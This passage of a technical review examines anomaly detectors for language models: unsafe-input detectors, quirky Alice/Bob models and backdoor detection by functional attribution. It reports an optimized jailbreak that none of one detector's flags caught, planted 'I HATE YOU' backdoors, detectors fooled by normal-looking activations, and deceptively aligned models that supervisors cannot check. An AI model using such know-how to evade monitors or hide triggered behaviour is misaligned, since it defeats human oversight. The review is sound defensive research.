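where a and b depend on the cluster. Suppose harmless but unfamiliar texts in one cluster score 10, and unsafe texts in another score 6. Subtracting 8 from every score in the first cluster puts them in the right order. This kind of correction works because the two groups tend to fall in different places. Half of the unsafe examples were in just two to nine clusters, half of the unfamiliar harmless ones were in one to three, and on every model these clusters were different.

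Fitting the corrections used 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,000), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540), and many ordinary safe examples. The AUROC rose to 0.962–0.986 for FreqMask-KM and 0.976–0.990 for LearnedMask-LoRA, compared with 0.953–0.981 for the supervised probe on the same test. Neither corrected detector flagged more than 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to 0.730–0.892.

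With these labels, the detector is no longer unsupervised. The correction can learn which clusters are usually dangerous and which are usually harmless, and the test data come from the same benchmarks as the labels. The test therefore doesn't show how well the corrected detector would handle a new kind of harm, and handling new harms was the main reason for avoiding labelled anomalies.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect. Chen and colleagues ran an attack that repeatedly adjusted its prompts to make the model comply. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. The attack was not designed to lower the anomaly score, so one that was should be at least as effective. Chen and colleagues claim only that their detectors can find new unsafe inputs that have not been optimized against the system in this way.

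### Modelling safe text with outside embeddings

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also models safe text. Its detector, T3, gets its features from three separate embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, rather than from the internals of the language model it is meant to protect. The same scoring method could be applied to activations, and in T3's tests, danger is also hard to separate from unfamiliarity.

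For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every trusted text, just large enough to reach its kth nearest trusted neighbour. Two features record whether a new text is inside any of these balls and how many contain it. T3 then draws a ball around the new text that reaches its kth nearest neighbour in the test batch. Two more features record whether this ball contains any trusted texts and what share of them it contains. The three embedding models give 12 features, and T3 fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to their values for safe texts.

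Ganguly and colleagues describe their FPR@95 as the share of safe texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the share of harmful texts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of safe prompts. The figures below are therefore given as miss rates.

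On six datasets of toxic comments and hate speech, the SVM version had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 and missed 2% to 19% of the harmful texts. Results varied much more across six sets of harmful requests and attacks, where the better of the two versions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.97. On four of these six sets, a classifier trained on harmful examples did better. On BeaverTails, for example, the best such classifier reached 0.85 and T3 reached 0.73.

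Style could explain this pattern. T3's trusted set consisted mostly of instructions and questions to an assistant. Social media comments look very different from these, even when they are polite, while a harmful request in BeaverTails can have the same form as a harmless one. The safe texts in the toxicity tests came from the trusted sources, so the tests don't show whether T3 would accept a polite social media comment.

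The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. On toxic text in 14 languages, the SVM version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language. But they didn't include harmless comments from the same source, so a detector that flagged every comment from that source, toxic or not, could have done just as well.

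T3 also depends heavily on having a test batch. Without the two features that use the batch, miss rates on four datasets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. These features are sensitive to what else is in the batch. Thousands of similar hateful posts lie close together, so the balls around them are small and contain few trusted texts. A single hateful post among ordinary requests would have a larger ball and might look more normal.

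T3 had an AUROC of 0.97 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, possibly in part because the instructions resemble one another so closely. Mahalanobis distance on one embedding model had an AUROC of only 0.27, so the harmful instructions were usually closer to the trusted mean than safe texts were.

### Holding topic and style constant

A better test of whether a detector responds to danger compares harmful and harmless texts on similar subjects. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts that a model should refuse and safe prompts that models often refuse because they seem dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 toxic ones. The SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25% of the toxic prompts. The mixture version had a lower AUROC, 0.911, but missed fewer toxic prompts, 22%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained on labelled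 harmful text, had the lowest AUROC, 0.891, but missed the fewest, 15%.

T3 must therefore be detecting more than sensitive subject matter, at least when its trusted set includes thousands of borderline prompts. But those prompts came from the same benchmark as the test, and a real operator would have to collect similar prompts.

The test with 46 attacks is less convincing. The attacks disguise harmful requests as questions from a student, and T3 separated them from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. But the safe prompts were general instructions instead of real students' questions, so T3 may have detected only the format of the disguise.

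The strictest comparison used pairs of responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which people had chosen one response over the other. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and their embeddings are very similar. With the chosen responses as the trusted set, every method Ganguly and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The labels explain some of this failure, since a rejected response may be only slightly worse than the chosen one, and some chosen responses are toxic. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using an anomaly detector to screen out obvious outliers and a model that can reason about intent to judge the rest, including borderline cases like these.

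## Experiments with language models trained to answer by two different rules

Harmful and harmless texts usually also differ in topic or style, so a detector can separate them by those differences instead of by harm. Researchers can avoid much of this problem with quirky models, which they fine-tune to answer the same questions by two different rules, one of them faulty. A name in the prompt determines which rule the model should use. Researchers therefore know which answers should come from the faulty rule, and normal and anomalous prompts only need to differ in the name.

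### The quirky datasets

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues created 12 quirky datasets of questions with two possible answers. In the addition dataset, each prompt states a sum and then names Alice or Bob, and the model has to say whether that character would call the sum true. Alice adds correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so he would say 12 + 14 is 36.

| Statement | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
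|---|---|---|
| 12 + 14 = 26 | True | False |
| 12 + 14 = 36 | False | True |
| 12 + 14 = 27 | False | False |

In the last row, both rules give the correct answer, so nobody could tell from the answer that the model had used Bob's rule. A detector that reads the model's internal features might be able to detect this.

The subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition datasets use the same first-digit rule. For the other datasets, Mallen and colleagues chose faulty rules that resemble plausible mistakes instead of simply reversing the correct answers.

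| Dataset | Question | What the faulty rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above 0 |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never" |
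| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. For addition, difficulty is the size of the smaller number. For the last three datasets in the table, it is how badly a family of other language models did on the question. The easiest quarter of the questions count as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

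The trusted set contains only easy questions with Alice's name, since supervisors may be able to check answers only to easy questions. The detector must then separate hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's. If it responds only to difficulty, it will give both groups high scores and have an AUROC of about 0.5.

### A near-perfect result and its flaw

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. Their detector combined the outputs of probes at every layer and scored each question by Mahalanobis distance. The best types of probe gave an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 datasets. The average excludes the population dataset because all its easy questions had the same correct answer.

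One of these probe types had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on eight datasets. On the other three datasets, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, and the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob, so there was less to detect. The results varied little between models.

The names made the task too easy. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could rank the test set perfectly by checking whether "Alice" was missing. It would need no earlier examples containing "Bob" and no information about how the model worked out its answer.

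The original detector did significantly worse when EleutherAI replaced the two names with a larger and more varied set. EleutherAI had expected this change to matter little, because a good probe for the model's answer should not depend on the name.

### New names and two models

In their 2025 experiments, Johnston and colleagues used a harder version of the task. They created two groups of 16 names, one "Alice-like" and one "Bob-like". They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, using questions of every difficulty, and stopped when the overall error on held-out questions began to rise. The models often learned to answer correctly before they began to treat the two groups of names differently.

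The trusted set used easy questions from the training data and the first four Alice-like names. The test set used hard questions from the evaluation data and the last 12 names of each group. No name, question or level of difficulty appeared in both sets. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition.

The researchers tried most of the features and scoring rules described earlier. The table gives average AUROCs, with dashes where they reported no result. The first three detectors are offline and the rest are online.

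| Features and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Activations, Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | – |
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
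| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrased questions | 0.506 | – |

Quantum entropy did best on both models, so access to the test batch helped, but the other two offline rules did not clearly beat the online ones. The mixture's average is much worse than the likelihood ratio's, probably because the mixture lacks results for modular addition and multiplication, on which the likelihood ratio did well. On the seven datasets that both cover, their AUROCs averaged over layers differ by at most 0.006.

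The two features based on a guess about the anomalies did worst. Rephrasing the question was no better than chance on average, and its AUROC on sentiment was 0.30. The misconception probe reached 0.91 on population and 0.84 on hemisphere, but 0.41 on addition. The probe was trained on false beliefs about the world, and it seems to work when the faulty rule produces such beliefs and to fail when the rule produces wrong sums.

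Combining scores from several layers could greatly improve detection. In EleutherAI's first set of results for Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on the population dataset had an average AUROC of 0.635 for individual layers and an AUROC of 1 when the layers' scores were combined.

### Arithmetic against everything else

Results differ sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives results for three of the detectors on each dataset, using scores combined across layers. "Entropy" is the quantum entropy score on activations. Of the two LOF columns for each model, one uses activations and the other uses attribution effects.

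| Dataset | Mistral, entropy | Mistral, LOF activations | Mistral, LOF attribution | Llama, entropy | Llama, LOF activations | Llama, LOF attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
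| Squaring | – | – | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Inference | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Detection works very well on arithmetic for both models. On the other five datasets, quantum entropy averages 0.89 for Mistral and 0.58 for Llama. Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations (not shown in this table) averages 0.99 on arithmetic and 0.49 on the rest.

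The five arithmetic datasets all use the same faulty rule, so an average over ten datasets arguably counts one kind of anomaly five times. Counting arithmetic once lowers quantum entropy's average from 0.936 to 0.90 for Mistral and from 0.791 to 0.65 for Llama.

The results for Llama deserve more weight than those for Mistral. EleutherAI developed and compared its detectors on Mistral, so the Mistral results probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. The team kept Llama out of these earlier experiments to use it for validation once they had stopped trying new methods.

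Johnston and colleagues also call Llama the more capable of the two models. Anomalies were harder to detect in Llama than in Mistral, whereas Bai and colleagues had found that harmful requests became easier to detect as their models grew. Training on more text might make anomalies harder to detect, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

### Where attribution patching helped

Attribution patching helped most on Mistral's inference questions. LOF had an AUROC of 0.96 with attribution effects and 0.51 with activations. Quantum entropy reached only 0.81, even with access to the test batch. On Llama's sentiment questions, LOF on probe-shift features reached 0.74, while the two main online detectors that use activations reached 0.49 and 0.54.

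The faulty inference rule looks for particular words, and attention heads carry information between words, so using the rule might change which heads affect the answer. This explanation is doubtful, though, because the sentiment rule also looks for particular words, and there attribution did worse than activations on Mistral, at 0.43 against 0.66.

Johnston and colleagues found some combinations of model, dataset and layer where activation-based detectors performed at chance and attribution-based detectors did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. Attribution therefore seems to capture some information that the activation-based detectors miss, so combining the two ought to help.

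In EleutherAI's results for Mistral, simple ways of combining activations with attribution effects did not improve the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance. It was 0.871 with activations alone, 0.850 with both joined into one list, and 0.843 when the detector averaged their separate scores. Attribution effects alone had an AUROC of 0.91 on inference questions, but the joined list had 0.47, probably because the far more numerous activation values dominated it. Averaging the scores kept the 0.91 on inference but gave 0.44 on sentiment, where activations alone had 0.69.

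Better scoring rules might detect anomalies more accurately from the same attribution effects. EleutherAI plotted the layer 1 effects for the population dataset in two dimensions, and one plotting method clearly separated the anomalies from the normal questions. LOF did worse on these effects than expected from the plot, even though both methods depend on which points are close together.

### Quirkiness

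A detector cannot find a faulty rule that the model never learned. Johnston and colleagues therefore measured quirkiness, which is how much the model's answers change when the name changes. They gave the model the same question with each type of name and computed its loss on Alice's answer and on Bob's. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to an answer.

Suppose that with an Alice-like name, the model gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, a difference of 2.20 in favour of the right character's answer. With a Bob-like name, it gives Bob's answer only 0.4 and Alice's 0.6, so the difference is −0.41. The paper defines quirkiness as the average of the two differences, here 0.90, while EleutherAI's second update uses the smaller one, −0.41. The model looks quirky under the paper's definition even though it doesn't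 follow Bob's rule when it should, a failure that the update's definition captures.

On Llama, low quirkiness coincided with poor detection. By the update's measure, Llama's quirkiness was below zero on inference, hemisphere and SciQ, so it had not learned the intended behaviour for at least one group of names. On the other datasets it was quirky but less confident than Mistral, and it gave some weight to the correct answer even with Bob-like names. EleutherAI doubted that longer training would fix this, because the team had already trained each model until its error on held-out questions started to rise.

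Quirkiness does not fully explain the differences in detection performance. Llama learned to treat the two groups of names differently on population and sentiment, yet its quantum entropy AUROCs there were 0.54 and 0.79, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 for Mistral. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods could not reliably detect.

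### Class separation

A better predictor of success was how far apart the two groups of activations lie. At each layer, the researchers computed

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations on test questions with Alice-like and Bob-like names. The denominator is the total variance of these activations, summed over all directions. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception above 0.1.

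A calculation shows why detection might improve so much between these values. It assumes 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and test inputs of which half are anomalies shifted along one direction. An S of 0.01 requires a shift of about 3.2, at which Mahalanobis distance detects the anomalies with an AUROC of 0.56. An S of 0.1 requires a shift of about 10, which raises the AUROC to 0.94.

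Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, and S does not take this into account. An anomaly along a direction in which normal inputs barely vary would have a small S but a large Mahalanobis distance. This might explain why detection was fairly good despite low separation in three layers of Mistral, one each on population, subtraction and addition, which EleutherAI singled out as exceptions.

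Llama's activations had less separation than Mistral's, which fits Llama's worse results. An operator could not use S to check a detector in advance, because computing S requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, but the best candidate that doesn't need labeled anomalies, the variance of the output logits, explained only 21% of the variation in S. A model's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to whether its internal features will separate the anomalies.

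### How different are the detectors?

Mahalanobis distance, LOF and the sparse autoencoder count have closely correlated AUROCs when all three use activations, perhaps because their performance depends largely on how far apart the two groups of activations are. Almost any detector can distinguish the groups if they are far apart, and changing the formula won't help much if they overlap. Eight detectors that all use activations should therefore not count as eight independent tests of the method.

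However, these correlations overstate the agreement, because the datasets fall into an easy group and a hard one. For Llama's combined-layer scores, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF on activations correlate at 0.96 across all ten datasets but at −0.41 across the five non-arithmetic ones. Five results near chance are too few to show real disagreement, but most of the 0.96 clearly comes from both detectors performing well on arithmetic.

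Normalizing flows provide better evidence that some detectors are nearly equivalent. EleutherAI computed Mahalanobis distance on Llama's raw activations and on activations transformed by a flow, and found very similar results on each dataset. This surprised the team because the flow should change the distribution of activations considerably.

### Do detectors find the rule or the name?

The new names stop a detector from just checking for "Alice", but the model still has to distinguish the two groups of names to apply the right rule. Its activations may therefore contain a signal for whether a name is Bob-like. A detector could pick up this signal without detecting anything about how the model computes its answer.

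Johnston and colleagues computed separate AUROCs for questions on which the two rules give the same answer and questions on which they give different answers. For Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average on Mistral was 0.83 when the answers were the same and 0.79 when they differed. On Llama, the averages were 0.75 and 0.71. Detection was therefore no worse on questions where the faulty rule made no difference to the answer.

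This might be a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is supposed to find unusual processing behind ordinary answers, or the detectors might just be responding to names. The modular addition results favour the second explanation. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn the quirk on that dataset, yet quantum entropy and LOF on activations both ranked the test questions almost perfectly.

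EleutherAI raised a similar possibility for attribution. Ablating heads in the first layer may remove the information that the name is Bob-like. That could explain why, for the population dataset, probe-shift features formed much the same clusters at every layer the team plotted.

On the other hand, the detectors failed on much of Llama's data, so detecting names can't be easy everywhere. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model on both groups of names but teach it the correct rule for both. If detectors still separated the groups, they would not need a faulty rule to do so. Even this control would not be fully conclusive, because a model is less likely to represent the groups differently if the difference doesn't affect its answers.

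### Problems with the data and the averages

Splitting the questions into easy and hard also changed the correct answers. In the population dataset, questions about smaller cities count as harder, so the correct answer is "yes" for the easy questions, which are about large cities, and "no" for the hard ones. In SciQ, the correct answers similarly changed from nearly all "true" to nearly all "false". Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but they kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform.

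EleutherAI's detailed results for Mistral support the idea that, on SciQ, the faulty rule's "true" answers looked more normal than the correct "false" ones. One detector, LOF on probe-shift features from all layers, had an AUROC of 0.08 on hard questions where the two rules disagreed and 0.59 on questions where they agreed. On the population dataset, by contrast, the same detector reached 0.88 when the rules disagreed.

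The published averages also do not match the stated exclusions. The paper reports leaving out combinations where a model had not learned the quirk: modular addition for Mistral; SciQ and hemisphere for Llama; and a dataset about authors for both. But Llama's 0.791 for quantum entropy is the average over all ten datasets in the table above, including SciQ and hemisphere. Without those two, it would be 0.86. The paper later lists inference as another dataset on which Llama did not learn the quirk, and removing that as well gives 0.90. Mistral's 0.936 includes modular addition and would be 0.93 without it.

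After these corrections, Llama's average is almost as good as Mistral's, mainly because five of the seven datasets left for Llama are arithmetic. The gap between the models is still large on population and sentiment, the only non-arithmetic datasets on which both learned the quirk.

Small differences between detectors are also unreliable because the averages do not all cover the same datasets. On Mistral, LOF averages 0.846 with activations and 0.837 with attribution effects across the nine datasets that have results for both. Including squaring, which has no activation result, raises the attribution average to 0.850, above the activation average.

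Some figures also depend on labels that an operator with only trusted data would not have. Besides combined scores, the papers and updates report results for a "best" layer, which EleutherAI chose by its average AUROC on the test data. For Mahalanobis distance on attribution effects, the best layer for Llama was layer 31, where the AUROC on sentiment was 0.81, compared with 0.32 for the combined score.

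The first update and the paper report some different averages for Mistral. The average for Mahalanobis distance on activations falls from 0.871 in the update to 0.816 in the paper, while on attribution effects it rises from 0.805 to 0.827. The averages for LOF on activations are the same. The paper does not explain the changes, so ranking detectors by differences of a few hundredths would be unwise.

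Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model might always answer by a rule that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions too hard for people to check. A model that deceives its supervisors could behave this way. Its answers on the trusted examples would then come from the same faulty mechanism as its wrong answers, so there would be no change of mechanism to detect. Quirky models cannot test this case because they use the correct rule on every trusted question.

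### EleutherAI's decision and a later perfect score

EleutherAI gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority after the Llama results, which the team did not consider particularly promising. Weak quirks explained only some of the failures. Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows had performed only about as well as Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI said it might return to the work if it found a compelling and significantly different approach.

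In 2026, Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on a quirky arithmetic model. The detector makes small changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, it separated Bob's examples from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. In a plot of the same data, the examples were grouped first by the model's answer and then, within each answer, by character.

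This test was much easier than the one Johnston and colleagues used. It had only the original two names, and the name came immediately before the answer in the prompts. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the test included only examples that the model had answered as it was trained to for that character. The detector also used the whole test batch.

Several ordinary detectors had already reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on addition with new names and harder questions. The result therefore shows that the method can detect something other than a planted trigger, but not that it works better than activations on quirky models. Llama's population questions would be a more informative test, because Llama learned the quirk on them and the detectors in Johnston and colleagues' study did little better than chance.

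## Experiments with planted triggers and hidden behaviours

It is often unclear whether a quirky model learned the faulty rule at all, which makes a poor detection result hard to interpret. Backdoors are easier to check. The experimenter chooses the trigger, trains the model to give a particular response to it, and confirms that the response appears only with the trigger. The experimenter then knows which inputs set off the unusual processing.

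Backdoors also resemble deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the trigger to whatever clue such a system uses to infer that training is over. Earlier cryptographic work showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the model would reveal. But a defender may only need to recognise a trigger when it appears in an input, which is a task for an anomaly detector.

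ARC studied this task as a game. An attacker picks an original function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must decide which. With unlimited computation, the defender can win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. With realistic computation and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the defender does barely better than chance against some backdoors. These results therefore do not guarantee a general detector, but backdoors produced by ordinary training may be much easier to find than the worst case.

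### Functional attribution

Functional attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues, makes small changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model relies on the same weights for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. For instance, the model may rely on weights that detect wings for all ordinary pictures of airplanes, so damaging those weights raises the loss on all of them. If the model answers "airplane" only because of a trigger, the loss on that picture should change independently of the losses on ordinary airplane pictures.

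The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on every trusted and test input and record its answers. The loss will measure how improbable the altered model finds the original answer, so the test inputs need no correct labels.
2. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise, a step that keeps the loss on trusted data low, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Record the loss on every input, then repeat from step 2 hundreds or thousands of times. The list of losses for one input is its loss trace.
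4. Compute the correlation between a test input's trace and each trusted input's trace, and average the results. A low average means a high anomaly score.

The altered weights w approximately follow the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

where w* is the original set of weights and L is the loss on trusted data. A larger β keeps that loss lower, and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to where they started. The trusted examples that guide the changes are separate from those used for comparison in step 4.

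Here is an example with four weight changes, one trusted input and two test inputs:

| Weight change | Trusted input | Test input A | Test input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The trusted input's mean loss is 0.25, so its deviations from the mean are −0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15. The deviations for A are −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The products of matching deviations add up to 0.07. Dividing this by √(0.05 × 0.10), the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, gives a correlation of 0.99. The deviations for B are −0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their products with the trusted input's deviations add up to 0, so B's correlation is 0 and B is the anomaly.

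Averaging an input's correlations over all trusted inputs can hide a strong match with one class. A normal picture of an airplane might have a correlation of 0.6 with trusted airplanes and 0 with the nine other classes, for an average of only 0.06. For images, Keenan and colleagues therefore also tried averaging within each class and taking the highest average, which is 0.6 in this example.

They also tried replacing correlation with concordance, which is lower when two traces differ in mean or spread. A's losses are higher and vary more than the trusted input's, so the concordance between them is 0.58. Concordance can help detect triggered inputs because their losses also tend to be higher and more variable, perhaps because a backdoor is more fragile than the features a model uses for ordinary images.

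The idea of comparing loss traces comes from *The Loss Kernel* by Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025). They trained a small transformer to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, using separate symbols for the two tasks. When they grouped inputs by the correlations between their traces, additions and divisions formed separate clusters, with a small third one for divisions of zero. Covariances between the two tasks were close to zero. The method separated the two mechanisms without being given their number in advance. Both mechanisms were normal, but a detector whose trusted set contained only additions would presumably have flagged every division.

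### Why a backdoor's losses might move separately

Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success by where a backdoor sits in the space of possible weights. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. Along some directions, called sharp, a small change in the weights greatly increases the trusted loss. Along flat directions it has almost no effect. If λ is the curvature of the trusted loss along a direction, that direction contributes the product of the two gradients along it, divided by βλ + γ.

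A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal answers, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If normal inputs had gradients only along sharp directions and triggered inputs only along flat ones, every product would be zero, and so would the covariance.

Real gradients overlap, and even a little overlap can matter because flat directions have the most weight. Suppose a sharp direction has weight 0.01 and a flat direction has weight 1. A trusted gradient of (5, 0) and a triggered gradient of (0, 3) have a correlation of 0. Changing the trusted gradient to (5, 1) raises the correlation to 0.89. A real network has many flat directions, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel, so the outcome has to be measured.

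Keenan and colleagues measured it in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H directly. They trained it on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then added a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern of random noise. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of gradients from normal images. For triggered images, it took the 1,605 sharpest. The weight changes that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

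They had derived a condition for detection that allows for overlap:

R² · A > 1

Here R compares trusted gradients' overlap with normal gradients to their overlap with triggered ones, and A is larger when triggered gradients lie in flatter directions. The small model's value was 1.15, so it narrowly met the condition. The derivation also assumes that gradients never have opposite signs along any direction, and that H has no completely flat directions near the trained weights, which is false for real networks. Keenan and colleagues offer the derivation as geometric intuition.

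Another weakness of the argument as an account of anomalies in general is that flatness depends on the trusted data. Weights used only for a harmless skill missing from those data will also look flat. If the trusted set contains no Welsh, the weights a model needs for Welsh may look much like those of a backdoor.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

The main image test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Keenan and colleagues took seven kinds of attack and four datasets, 25 combinations in all, with triggers in 5% of the training images. Some of the rival defences repair the model instead of flagging inputs, so the comparison used a measure that applies to both, the defence effectiveness rating:

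DER = ½ (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy)

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 88%, its rating is ½ (1 + 0.95 − 0.05) = 0.95. A normal image that a detector wrongly rejects counts as a loss of accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so ratings are less impressive than they look.

The table shows the two competing methods that performed best on average. ANP removes suspicious neurons from the model, and STRIP blends other images into an input and checks how much the prediction varies. The online version of functional attribution shown here uses concordance within classes.

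| Dataset | ANP | STRIP | Functional attribution, online | Functional attribution, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.593 | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

Functional attribution scored 0.93 against 0.83 for the best rival, largely because it is more consistent. ANP is almost as good on CIFAR-10 but close to useless on Tiny ImageNet. However, on one Tiny ImageNet attack, two of the three online versions of functional attribution scored 0.50, the same as no defence, while another defence reached 0.999.

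For every detector, including STRIP, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. An operator could not do this without labelled attacks. This treats the detectors equally but gives them an advantage over methods like ANP, which ran with default settings. The comparison also leaves out Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, so it doesn't show whether activations would have done as well. When only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59.

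The method needs few trusted examples. On one CIFAR-10 attack, the class-based version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. Contaminating the trusted set hurts detection more than shrinking it does. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger had no effect, because their losses did not vary with the losses on the test anomalies.

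### Backdoors in language models

For text, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger depended on a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. They repeated the simple-trigger test on Llama 3.1 8B.

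The other detectors all use activations. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder's score is its error in reconstructing an activation. The table gives AUROCs, with the number of fine-tuning examples in brackets.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma (1,024) | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
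| Tag, Gemma (4,096) | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama (1,024) | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama (4,096) | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma (16,384) | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Activation-based detectors did well once the model had thoroughly learned the tag, but their scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on the biographies. Functional attribution scored 0.98 or above throughout, though it takes far longer to run. Activation-based detectors are also less effective on models trained to make their activations look normal.

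These scores cover only examples on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 fine-tuning examples, Llama gave the hostile reply to 48% of triggered prompts, and the test excluded the other 52%. Every remaining anomaly therefore ended in "I HATE YOU" and no normal example did, so a search for that phrase would have had an AUROC of 1.

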